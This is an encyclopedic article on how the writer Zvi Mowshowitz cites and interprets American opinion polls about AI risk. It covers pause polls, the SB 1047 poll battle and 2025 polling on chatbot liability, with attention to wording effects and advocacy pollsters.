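# Zvi Mowshowitz on polling and public opinion about AI risk

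## Mowshowitz, his newsletter and the polls he cites

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He thinks that advanced AI may kill everyone, and he wants companies and governments to be far more careful with it. He often cites opinion polls, most of which find that Americans dislike AI and want the government to regulate it. He agrees that AI needs rules, but the polls are awkward evidence for him because people often want rules that he thinks would do harm, and often for reasons that he thinks are mistaken.

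Mowshowitz spent about ten years playing and writing about Magic: The Gathering, a trading-card game with a professional circuit. *Class of 2007*, a Hall of Fame profile on Magic.gg, lists his win at the 2001 Pro Tour in Tokyo. After that, as he told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*, he bet on sports, founded a medical start-up that never found a market, and traded for Jane Street Capital. In early 2020 he began writing about COVID-19, and the posts became weekly. As the pandemic wound down, he joked that he should replace them with weekly posts about AI. His readers took the joke seriously, and AI is now his full-time job. His concern about existential risk from AI is older, and he dates it to about 2007.

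In early 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, Mowshowitz put his probability of "doom" at about 70%. People in the field use the word loosely for human extinction or a comparably final loss. His estimate depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Current models already answer questions about human values tolerably well, but he thinks the hard part comes when AI systems design their own successors. If each version only copies its values into the next, he argues, small errors will add up over many rounds, so alignment will last only if each version actively tries to improve its values. He saw signs of this in Claude, Anthropic's model, and they left him more hopeful than he had expected, but he still did not think success was the likelier outcome.

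Mowshowitz does not think solving alignment would be enough to prevent doom. In August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he argued that if many obedient superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) compete for resources, humans still lose out and lose control. On this view, a 95% chance of solving alignment means the probability of doom is at least 5%, and it could be much higher.

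Public opinion matters to Mowshowitz because he thinks the world may need a long pause in AI development, which would require public consent. In *AI #138 Part 2*, a post from October 2025, he wrote that if a pause is needed, either much stronger evidence will win people over in time, or "someone builds it [superintelligence], and then everyone dies."

### How polls enter the weekly posts

The core of the newsletter is a numbered weekly round-up. *AI #153*, from early 2026, has 27 headed sections, covering everyday uses of chatbots, jobs, chips and regulation, and ending with jokes. Mowshowitz quotes news stories, charts and other people's social-media posts under each heading and adds comments ranging from one line to several pages. He told McKenzie that he expects readers to pick and choose. When there is too much material for one post, he splits it, with capabilities mostly in the first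 part and policy and alignment mostly in the second. He also writes posts on single topics. In *AI #170* he wrote that he had kept to a schedule of five posts a week for many months and was relaxing it during a lull in the news.

Many of the headings recur from week to week. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers bills, lobbying and proposals, and often includes polls about what the government should do. A section with that title, in the singular, appeared as early as *AI #15*. More general findings on how people feel about AI have appeared under "People Really Dislike AI", in *AI #138 Part 2*. *AI #156 Part 2*, from February 2026, has a section called "People Really Hate AI". Its entry in the table of contents adds, "Alas, it is mostly for the wrong reasons." The section contains a journalist's reporting from Washington and no poll.

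The section in *AI #138 Part 2* is fairly typical of how he handles a poll. He begins by saying that people do not like AI, especially Americans, and then shows charts. His text does not name the pollster behind the first chart or say anything about samples or question wording. He accepts the poll as a measure of what people want but disagrees with them on policy, writing that whenever he sees polls about what to do, the public wants to regulate AI "in ways that I believe would go too far".

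Elsewhere he doubts the answers themselves. *AI #156 Part 2* also discusses a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how much existential risk might be worth accepting for the chance to save people now alive from dying of old age. Mowshowitz objected to the paper's premises, partly because a majority of people, when asked, set their threshold below 1%. He did not think people would hold to that figure if they faced the choice for real, though he expected that their true threshold "still would not be high".

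### Who asks the questions

The polls in his posts come from several kinds of organisation, and a reader needs to know which is which.

The Pew Research Center is a non-partisan institute that takes no position on the policies it asks about. It surveys its own standing panel, the American Trends Panel. Pew recruits members at random, mostly by writing to a sample of addresses, and does not accept volunteers. It also repeats the same questions for years, so its figures can show changes over time.

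YouGov is a commercial firm with a large online panel that people sign up to join. It publishes its own polls, and other organisations often hire it to put their questions to its panel. A "YouGov poll" may therefore contain questions written by a client with a stake in the answer.

News organisations also commission polls, usually from professional polling firms. NBC News, CBS News and the Associated Press published poll results on AI in 2026. These polls tend to be quick and topical, and the headline may give only one number out of dozens.

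The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), founded in 2023, is an advocacy pollster, meaning it commissions polls and also campaigns on the issue it polls. It favours caution on AI. Mowshowitz has cited its surveys many times, including those on SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. An advocacy pollster's figures can be accurate, but it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, so the exact wording deserves more attention than it would in a Pew survey.

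### Support, salience and wording effects

*Support* is the share of respondents who favour a proposal when a pollster asks about it, and it does not carry over to similar proposals. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. "Slow" is also vague, so someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down has not endorsed any particular way of doing it. In *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz argued that a real slowdown would have to restrict training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models, and that delaying public releases was the wrong way to achieve one.

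*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and so how far it may affect their vote. Mowshowitz's August interview took place on the day of Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate, in which one candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, had a 22-point platform on AI. Mowshowitz works on AI full-time and thinks it may kill everyone, yet he declined to be a single-issue voter because he thinks which party controls the Senate matters more. A politician can reasonably suspect that people who have only told a pollster they favour regulation won't choose a candidate based on AI either.

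A *wording effect* is a change in poll answers caused by the phrasing of the question or its answer options. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls from that year. The share of adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said "too fast". In a poll of voters that Gold (2026) covered in *The public wants a say in AI development*, only half said so. Wording probably does not explain the whole spread, since the polls also differed in date and sample. But someone arguing a case can choose a figure from a range more than twenty points wide and still quote the poll accurately.

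### What Americans think of AI now

The best long-run evidence comes from Pew, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

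| Year | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) | Equally both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. The national figure has barely moved since, partly because opposite changes in two age groups have offset each other. Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

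Pew's question is also limited as evidence of people's views on extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans. It is about daily life, and a person can be "more concerned than excited" because of job losses, fake videos or bad advice from chatbots.

NBC News asked more bluntly whether people viewed AI positively or negatively. It polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, 2026, and found 26% positive and 46% negative. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, compared these ratings with those of the other subjects in the same poll. The last column below is 100 minus the positive and negative percentages.

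| Subject | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Net | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | 61 | −53 | 31 |
| Democratic Party | 30 | 52 | −22 | 18 |
| AI | 26 | 46 | −20 | 28 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 38 | 56 | −18 | 6 |
| Republican Party | 37 | 51 | −14 | 12 |
| Donald Trump | 41 | 53 | −12 | 6 |

As Angelo wrote, Americans like AI less than they like ICE or Trump. AI has a lower positive share and a lower net score than either, but fewer voters view it negatively than anything else in the table. Its net score is low because so few voters view it positively. More than a quarter of voters had neither a positive nor a negative view of AI, while almost everyone had made up their mind about Trump. Voters without a settled view are presumably the most likely to answer differently after a change in wording or a year of bad news.

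Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, to see how much the general picture depends on the wording. He used only surveys with random samples, which excluded YouGov's because they draw on panels that anyone can join. He based this rule on a notorious opt-in poll in which one in five adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust never happened. Pew later asked its own random panel the same question and got a figure of 3%.

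The gap between negative and positive views of AI varies widely between surveys. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup also found 9% positive. In Quinnipiac's survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, which left only about a tenth of respondents in neither group. Negative respondents outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by about eight to five in Quinnipiac's. Pew's middle answer is the most likely explanation for the difference, but Roser's comparison cannot prove it, because Quinnipiac polled by telephone and asked about harm, while Pew used an online panel and asked about feelings. A clean test would ask random halves of the same sample one question with and without a middle answer.

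Even Pew's own trend has a similar small flaw. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", so some of the rise from 37% to 52% may come from the wording.

In all five surveys, more Americans are negative than positive about AI. Strong opinions are also mostly negative, with 17% in the Ipsos survey calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% calling it "extremely good". The parties differ by only seven points in Pew's survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. It is therefore safe to say that Americans are negative about AI on balance, but not to say how negative they are.

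Roser also cites a question much closer to Mowshowitz's own worry. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those asked, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That seems fair, but people with very little belief in the danger could still say they were concerned, because the pollster named it first and described it only as something that "could potentially" happen. The poll doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans would bring up extinction if asked simply what bothers them about AI.

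## The AI Policy Institute polls of 2023 and the SB 1047 polls of 2024

### A pause and extinction, spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI. It called on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In a poll soon afterwards, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

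Mowshowitz covered the poll in his weekly post in early April. He called the question at least somewhat slanted and expected less support with neutral wording, but still thought the result showed a pause was overwhelmingly popular. The question was slanted because it mentioned about a thousand worried experts and nobody who disagreed with them. Respondents also had no way of knowing how narrow the proposal was. Mowshowitz thought that at most three companies could train a model stronger than GPT-4 within six months, and he complained that critics of the letter argued as if all progress in AI would stop. Some of the 69% may have misread the proposal in the same way and supported it for that reason.

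The same post covered a YouGov survey of more than 20,000 adults, in which 19% said they were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% said they were somewhat concerned. Mowshowitz argued that a sane person with that worry would want to slow AI down. But he also wanted readers to keep in mind, when they looked at these numbers, that about half of Americans tell pollsters they expect a third world war within ten years, and that in 2010 about 40% expected Jesus to return by 2050.

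Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans about both subjects again that April, in more neutral words. It surveyed 2,444 adults from an online panel and adjusted the results to match the US population. Its question on the pause mentioned only "some" technology leaders who had signed the letter, and included the view of others who disagreed. This time 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

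Mowshowitz was therefore right that a more neutral question would get less support, although wording may not explain the whole 18-point drop. Rethink Priorities used a different panel and offered a neutral answer, which the first YouGov question had not. Another YouGov poll tried three versions of the question and found 58% to 61% in support, including 60% for a version that briefly stated the case against a pause. Even in the Rethink Priorities survey, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one, so the popularity of a pause did not depend on the slanted question.

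The extinction results were much more fragile. Because people can call themselves "concerned" about extinction without thinking it likely, Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and worry separately. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In daily life, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and about 4% chose AI, which came last among the five specific causes, behind pandemics and asteroids.

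The 4% figure understates how worried people were, because each respondent could choose only one answer, and someone who thinks AI very dangerous can still rank nuclear war above it. The 22% is a better guide to how many took the risk seriously. If 51% supported a pause and only 22% thought extinction moderately likely within 50 years, then more than half of the pause's supporters thought it slightly likely at most. Some of them may have felt that a slight chance was reason enough to stop. Others presumably had different worries, or supported a pause because it sounded cautious.

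Opinion about AI in general was just as sensitive to how the question was asked. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. A few months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found that only 9% expected more good than harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities suspected that the phrase made people imagine something frightening, though it could not be sure this explained the difference.

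### AIPI's first poll

AIPI published its first poll that August in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). YouGov had surveyed 1,001 voters in July, of whom 72% wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. Most thought that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, though the release gives the share as 83% in one place and 86% in another. And 76% believed that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

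AIPI's 76% is more than three times the 22% from Rethink Priorities, but the two don't contradict each other, because the questions were different. AIPI asked only about what "could" happen, as Quinnipiac did in 2026, while Rethink Priorities asked how likely the outcome was and set a date. The 76% is therefore very weak evidence of how much danger people expect.

AIPI said openly in its launch statement that it planned to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act. It complained that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and conceded that AI was less salient than other political issues.

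### Four polls on one bill

SB 1047 gave pollsters something more definite to ask about. The bill, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, above the estimated cost of any model then known. Their developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and the state could have sued them if they caused or threatened serious harm after neglecting precautions. In mid-August 2024 a legislative committee softened the bill, in part by replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, the legal standard under which a company is liable only if it failed to take sensible precautions.

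Mowshowitz supported the bill throughout that summer. He read all of it for *Guide to SB 1047*, where he called many of the changes strict improvements but acknowledged that some compromises weakened the bill's protections.

AIPI polled Californians about SB 1047 in July and again in early August. A few days later the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, ran its own poll. In September AIPI ran another poll, this time agreeing on the questions with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill.

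| Sponsor | Dates (2024) | Framing | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59 | 20 |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | The bill as then written, before the amendments | 65 | 25 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | A new agency, fines on startups and lost jobs, with no argument in favour | 28 | 46 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | The bill's main powers, with arguments agreed by both sides | 62 | 25 |

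The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) includes the July questions in full. AIPI described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused them of "fear mongering" and feared the bill would harm innovation, create red tape and drive companies out of the state.

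The same 1,000 people gave noticeably different answers to later questions in the survey. While 59% supported the legislation in the opening question, 52% thought Governor Gavin Newsom should sign it, and only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it. Opposition did not grow to match, as 15% wanted a vote against and 38% weren't sure. Single provisions had more support than the whole bill when AIPI described them without mentioning any cost, with 74% supporting and 5% opposing a requirement for safety measures for advanced AI. AIPI could therefore have truthfully reported support of anywhere from 47% to 74%, depending on the question it chose.

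By August the debate had shifted to amendments that the AI company Anthropic wanted in exchange for supporting the bill, and AIPI asked voters about several of them. AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* (2024) reported that voters opposed them all. Voters preferred to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred rather than hold companies liable only after a catastrophe (69% to 17%). They also wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to oversee the companies (56% to 16%). AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger bill.

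Mowshowitz was more careful, telling readers in *AI #77* that AIPI was a potentially biased source and that they should look at the wording, "as usual". He linked to the full results and called the wording of the question on whether enforcement should come before or after harm "quite fair", but he did not treat the answers as a guide to what the law should be. He had already concluded from many such surveys, and would again in 2025, that the public wants more regulation than he thinks wise. He added that people support it without knowing whether it is well designed.

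The same post covers amendments that went against the majorities AIPI had just reported. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and limited the penalties a company could face when it had caused no harm. Mowshowitz was sorry to lose some provisions, but he thought the result was still a good bill and kept supporting it. Two weeks later, in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, he described the online fight over SB 1047 as one between libertarians and more extreme libertarians, all of whom hated regulation, and added that "the public, alas, does not."

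### The Chamber of Commerce poll

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) lists the Chamber's questions, which Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, asked 1,005 likely voters. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave the state. The question did not mention safety or give any reason to support the bill. It ended by asking respondents for their view "given everything you just read".

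The result was 46% against and 28% in favour. Rosenblatt's summary adds that voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. Voters had read that claim in the question, but none of the questions he printed asked them about it.

Critics called this a push poll, meaning here a poll with a question worded to produce the answer its sponsor wants. Garrison Lovely obtained the wording and reported on it in The American Prospect, where he quoted Wiener's complaint that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". A spokeswoman for the Chamber replied that the language came directly from the bill and pointed to its financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but a small startup would have faced them only if it had spent more than $100 million training a model. Lovely also quoted a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill,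 who found the Chamber's question badly biased and AIPI's much fairer. The strategist allowed that people could argue about which points AIPI should have included.

The critics were right about this question. It still didn't produce a majority against the bill, because 26% of respondents stayed neutral. The poll is probably most useful for showing how soft the support was. In early August AIPI found Californians in favour by 40 points, and within a week the Chamber found them against by 18. Public opinion can't have moved that far in a week, so most respondents evidently knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them.

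### How far the joint poll answers AIPI's critics

AIPI's polls had critics too. According to an opinion piece in The Guardian, groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all the polls that showed it was popular, and opponents dismissed the results as biased. One of the bill's sponsors, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, had paid for a poll in May that found 77% support. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, reported in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80% of voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

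The July wording partly supports the opponents' complaint. It is hard to oppose liability for companies that "did not take appropriate precautions", and much of the work in a bill like this is deciding which precautions are appropriate. Part of AIPI's summary of the opposing case was also an accusation of fear-mongering, which is more an insult than a reason to vote against a bill.

The September poll was meant to settle the matter. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024) explains that Colson developed the questions with Ball, who was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The new description of the bill listed its requirements, including audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also gave opponents a better argument, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. Opponents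 thought open-source AI was essential for competition and even for safety research. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

Mowshowitz thought this vindicated AIPI. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, from October 2024, he compared the new 37-point lead with July's 39-point lead and concluded that question wording had not substantially distorted the earlier results. He wanted more polls written jointly by opposing sides. He also asked people to remember this poll when they judged AIPI's "house effect", a pollster's usual lean in one direction, and the next time they heard that its wording was horribly biased.

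He has a good case on the headline figure, because a large majority supported the bill even though one of its critics helped write the question. But the comparison with July isn't a controlled test, because legislators had since amended the bill, both sides had campaigned for two months, and the September sample consisted of likely voters. The July poll was also the AIPI poll that best matched the joint poll. In late August, AIPI had found 70% support, eight points more than the joint poll.

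The joint poll also asked which side's arguments people agreed with, and here the change was much larger. Supporters had led opponents by 57% to 16% in July and by 70% to 16% in early August. In the joint poll, whose questions Ball helped write, they led by 54% to 28%. The poll now included a more serious version of the opponents' case, with the claims that lawmakers should deal with current harms first and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. The campaign may explain some of the opponents' gain, but the result suggests that AIPI's earlier polls had made the opponents' arguments look less persuasive than they were. When AIPI and Ball named well-known people and organisations on each side, the supporters' lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%.

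The two sides asked different questions about who should regulate AI, and neither settled the matter. The Chamber asked whether policies for safe AI were best handled at the federal or the state level, and 51% chose federal and 25% state. The joint poll asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47% wanted California to take the lead while 34% still wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. The two results are compatible, since a person can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if Congress never passes one. OpenAI argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that a federal law would be better. Mowshowitz agreed with that preference but did not expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

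### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, an account by supporters on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, since smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous.

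Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom. He argued that a bill covering more models would have been more likely to be vetoed. He thought the real reasons were some mix of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Ball had suggested that Newsom chose to announce the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would be paying attention. Citing the polls, Mowshowitz added that Newsom did this because the bill was very popular and he didn't want people to know he had vetoed it.

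This may be true, but the polls can't show what Newsom was thinking. The timing may be only because he had waited until almost the last possible moment to decide and had few days left to choose from.

The motive is also a little hard to reconcile with something Mowshowitz conceded in the same post. He called it a "highly valid" objection that voters had not thought about SB 1047 and did not much care about it. In AIPI's July survey, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. These answers probably overstate how much people cared, because respondents had just spent twelve questions thinking about SB 1047. If so few votes depended on the bill, Newsom had little to fear from a veto on any day of the week, though he also had nothing to lose by hiding it.

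Mowshowitz thought this could change. Among the things that might change Newsom's mind, he listed the rising salience of AI and an incident serious enough that Newsom would no longer benefit from siding with the industry. Mowshowitz expected more regulation in any case, but feared it would be the wrong kind. Newsom had said he wanted rules on particular uses of AI, which Mowshowitz thought would burden everyone who used the technology and do essentially nothing to prevent extinction.

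## The 2025 poll on suing AI companies and the reasons people dislike AI

In *AI #138 Part 2*, from October 2025, Mowshowitz discussed a poll in which Americans wanted AI companies to be liable for harmful advice from an ordinary chatbot. That liability would be much broader than under SB 1047, a bill vetoed a year earlier that would have held the companies only to reasonable care. His comments on the poll are among his bluntest statements that a popular AI policy would be a bad one.

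### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Just before he turns to liability, Mowshowitz remarks that people also don't trust governments to regulate AI, except for the EU, "which to be fair has one job". He doesn't name a survey, but he was probably looking at Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which came out the same month. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and asked 3,605 Americans the trust questions in March.

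| Regulator | Trust, median country (%) | Distrust, median country (%) | Trust, Americans (%) | Distrust, Americans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 | 34 | 43 | 40 |
| United States | 37 | 48 | 44 | 47 |
| China | 27 | 60 | 13 | 76 |

If this was his source, his summary is too gloomy. Pew also asked people about their own country, and 55% trusted it to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). National figures ran from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Americans were less trusting than most but were almost evenly split. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2026 puts Americans' trust in their own government at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. That figure seems to come from a different survey, which asked about "responsible" regulation.

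In the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that polls on these issues "consistently show almost no partisan split". Democrats and Republicans worry about AI to a similar degree, but Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate it. The gap presumably has more to do with who was president than with AI.

People who want AI companies controlled but doubt that the government can do it have a reason to favor lawsuits, because a court can make a company pay for harm that no official foresaw.

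### What the liability polls asked

Mowshowitz took his charts on liability from an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper in the online magazine The Argument. His text gives no sample size or percentages. He reported that people wanted chatbots to meet professional standards of care and wanted companies to be liable whenever a chatbot's advice led to harm. He called this a "rather overwhelming opinion" across party, gender, income, education and race. He added that AI companies should note that the least supportive group was people who had not voted. One of Piper's readers remarked that the non-voters were unsure, which would mean that the companies have few firm supporters even in that group.

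Other polls from the period found majority support for holding AI companies liable. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports a September 2025 online survey of 1,700 registered voters, in which 62% thought that people harmed by "false, misleading or illegal recommendations" from AI should be able to hold the company liable. An earlier AIPI poll asked more broadly about harms from the technology that companies create, and found 73% in favour of liability and 11% against. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots' Impacts, Polling Finds* describes a February 2025 survey of more than 2,000 voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to BABL AI, 87% of them would hold companies responsible if a chatbot encouraged self-harm or violence. All three sponsors are advocacy pollsters, and support was highest for the question that named the most shocking harm.

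Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion from Piper's charts. He wrote that the public does not want a threshold of reasonable care, and wants to be able to sue no matter how wise or appropriate the advice was. The three polls above can't confirm this, because a voter who reads about "false, misleading or illegal" recommendations may well be picturing a careless company. Most Californians in AIPI's July 2024 survey also supported a bill that made companies liable only if they had neglected precautions. People seem to favour whichever liability rule the pollster describes. To find out whether they prefer the stricter one, a pollster would have to offer both and mention that chatbots might stop answering health questions under the stricter rule.

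Some respondents might not mind that. In *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, a YouGov poll that seems from its spelling to be British, 54% said AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even if they stop short of a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan. Only 27% would allow it. On personalised legal advice, 49% were against and 27% in favour, though slightly more people would allow financial advice than forbid it. These answers support Mowshowitz's reading of the public better than the liability questions do.

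### Why he would refuse the public's request

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Mowshowitz thought that if chatbots had to meet professional standards when giving advice on any subject, and companies were liable for any harmful outcome "without conditionals", chatbots probably "could not survive this even in a neutered form".

He argues from the company's incentives. Millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms. Even if nearly all the answers are good, some users will be harmed by following the advice, and under strict liability the company would pay for each case. It would earn nothing extra from the users it had sent to hospital in time. The cheapest policy would be to refuse all medical questions, and people who would have benefited from an answer would not get one.

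Piper, whose article supplied the charts, also did not want to extend liability everywhere voters demanded it, because there were plenty of cases in which an AI had saved a life by telling someone to go to the emergency room. Mowshowitz agreed, writing, "We absolutely do not want to give the public what it wants here." He had once expected that society would not tolerate AI systems that gave medical and legal advice without a licence and sometimes got it wrong, and he was very happy to have been mistaken.

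Other writers have applied this argument to the hardest cases, those involving suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* endorses an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, who argue that less liability might make chatbots safer for people in distress. One of Piper's readers likewise asked whether more people would die if AI systems refused to discuss suicide at all.

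The argument is right about which way strict liability pushes companies, but it doesn't show how far they would go. Another of Piper's readers feared that companies would either refuse medical questions or answer them only from officially approved sources. A chatbot that recites official guidance would be worse than today's chatbots, but it would still exist. How much liability is too much depends heavily on how many people chatbots help and harm, and neither Mowshowitz nor Piper tried to count them.

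### The liability he does want

Mowshowitz sympathises with the companies when an AI makes a mistake, gives poor advice or fails to report a user to the authorities. As a rule of thumb, he suggests asking whether it would be just to sue a human friend for saying the same thing, which it usually would not be.

But he also wants "some standard of care", with the right to sue a company that fails to meet it. He wants this especially when the harm falls on third parties, and even more when an AI causes or enables a catastrophe. In everyday matters, he would let people sue a company that fails to take reasonable care, much as they can already sue one another, and he thinks existing law probably allows this.

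He doesn't explain why third parties should count for more. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives a reason in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). We generally trust people who take a risk for their own benefit to weigh the two tolerably well. But someone whose car pollutes the air has little reason to consider the harm, because most of it falls on other people. Similarly, a user can double-check a chatbot's advice about a headache, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI's help never agreed to the risk. Weil adds that lawsuits work best when the harm is concentrated on a few victims. They fail in the case of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Liability can reduce that risk only if the fear of claims over smaller disasters makes companies more careful in general.

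Under a reasonable care standard, fault can also be hard to prove, because the victim may not know what went wrong inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can often find fault without knowing this. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Inferring fault from the outcome works less well for advice, because a bad outcome may follow a sensible answer.

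Piper and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, hold views similar to Mowshowitz's. Wiblin thought companies should not be liable merely because a chatbot's advice turned out badly for a user, since otherwise "we just won't get LLMs to use". He found liability more plausible if a company had been negligent in designing the model. Piper favored lawsuits more strongly. She wanted companies to be liable when their models help users commit crimes or talk users into scams, and expected that companies would then work hard to prevent this. She also criticized companies that claim to be building something like a god but compare it to a laptop when sued.

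That complaint is a problem for Mowshowitz's rule of thumb. People don't usually sue a friend over bad medical advice, partly because the friend never claimed to be a doctor, whereas AI companies advertise how well their models do on expert exams. One of Piper's readers replied that boasting is not normally grounds for a lawsuit in other industries. The comparison to a friend probably works for casual conversation, but less well for products that companies sell as substitutes for professionals.

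### Disliking AI for the wrong reasons

In the liability debate, Mowshowitz thought that people had chosen the wrong remedy. Four months later, in *AI #156 Part 2*, he also complained that people hate AI "mostly for the wrong reasons". He was commenting on a report by Jasmine Sun, a writer who had gone to Washington to talk to people across the political spectrum and concluded that "we are *really* not ready for how much people hate AI". He said that many of the worries she listed were "phantoms" and that none concerned catastrophic or existential risk.

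Sun's conversations in Washington are not a sample of the public, and she had also heard that people who expect AI to kill everyone now regularly visited some Republican Senate offices. But surveys support Mowshowitz on the main point. A 2025 poll by Seismic, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that growing majorities in a March poll feared for jobs and education. Voters answered in their own words in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, and one father wrote that ChatGPT had turned his teenage daughter against her family.

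Some of the popular reasons for disliking AI rest on false beliefs. Others, such as a parent's fear for a child or a worker's fear of losing a job, may be accurate, and Mowshowitz can fault them only for leaving out what he considers a far larger danger.

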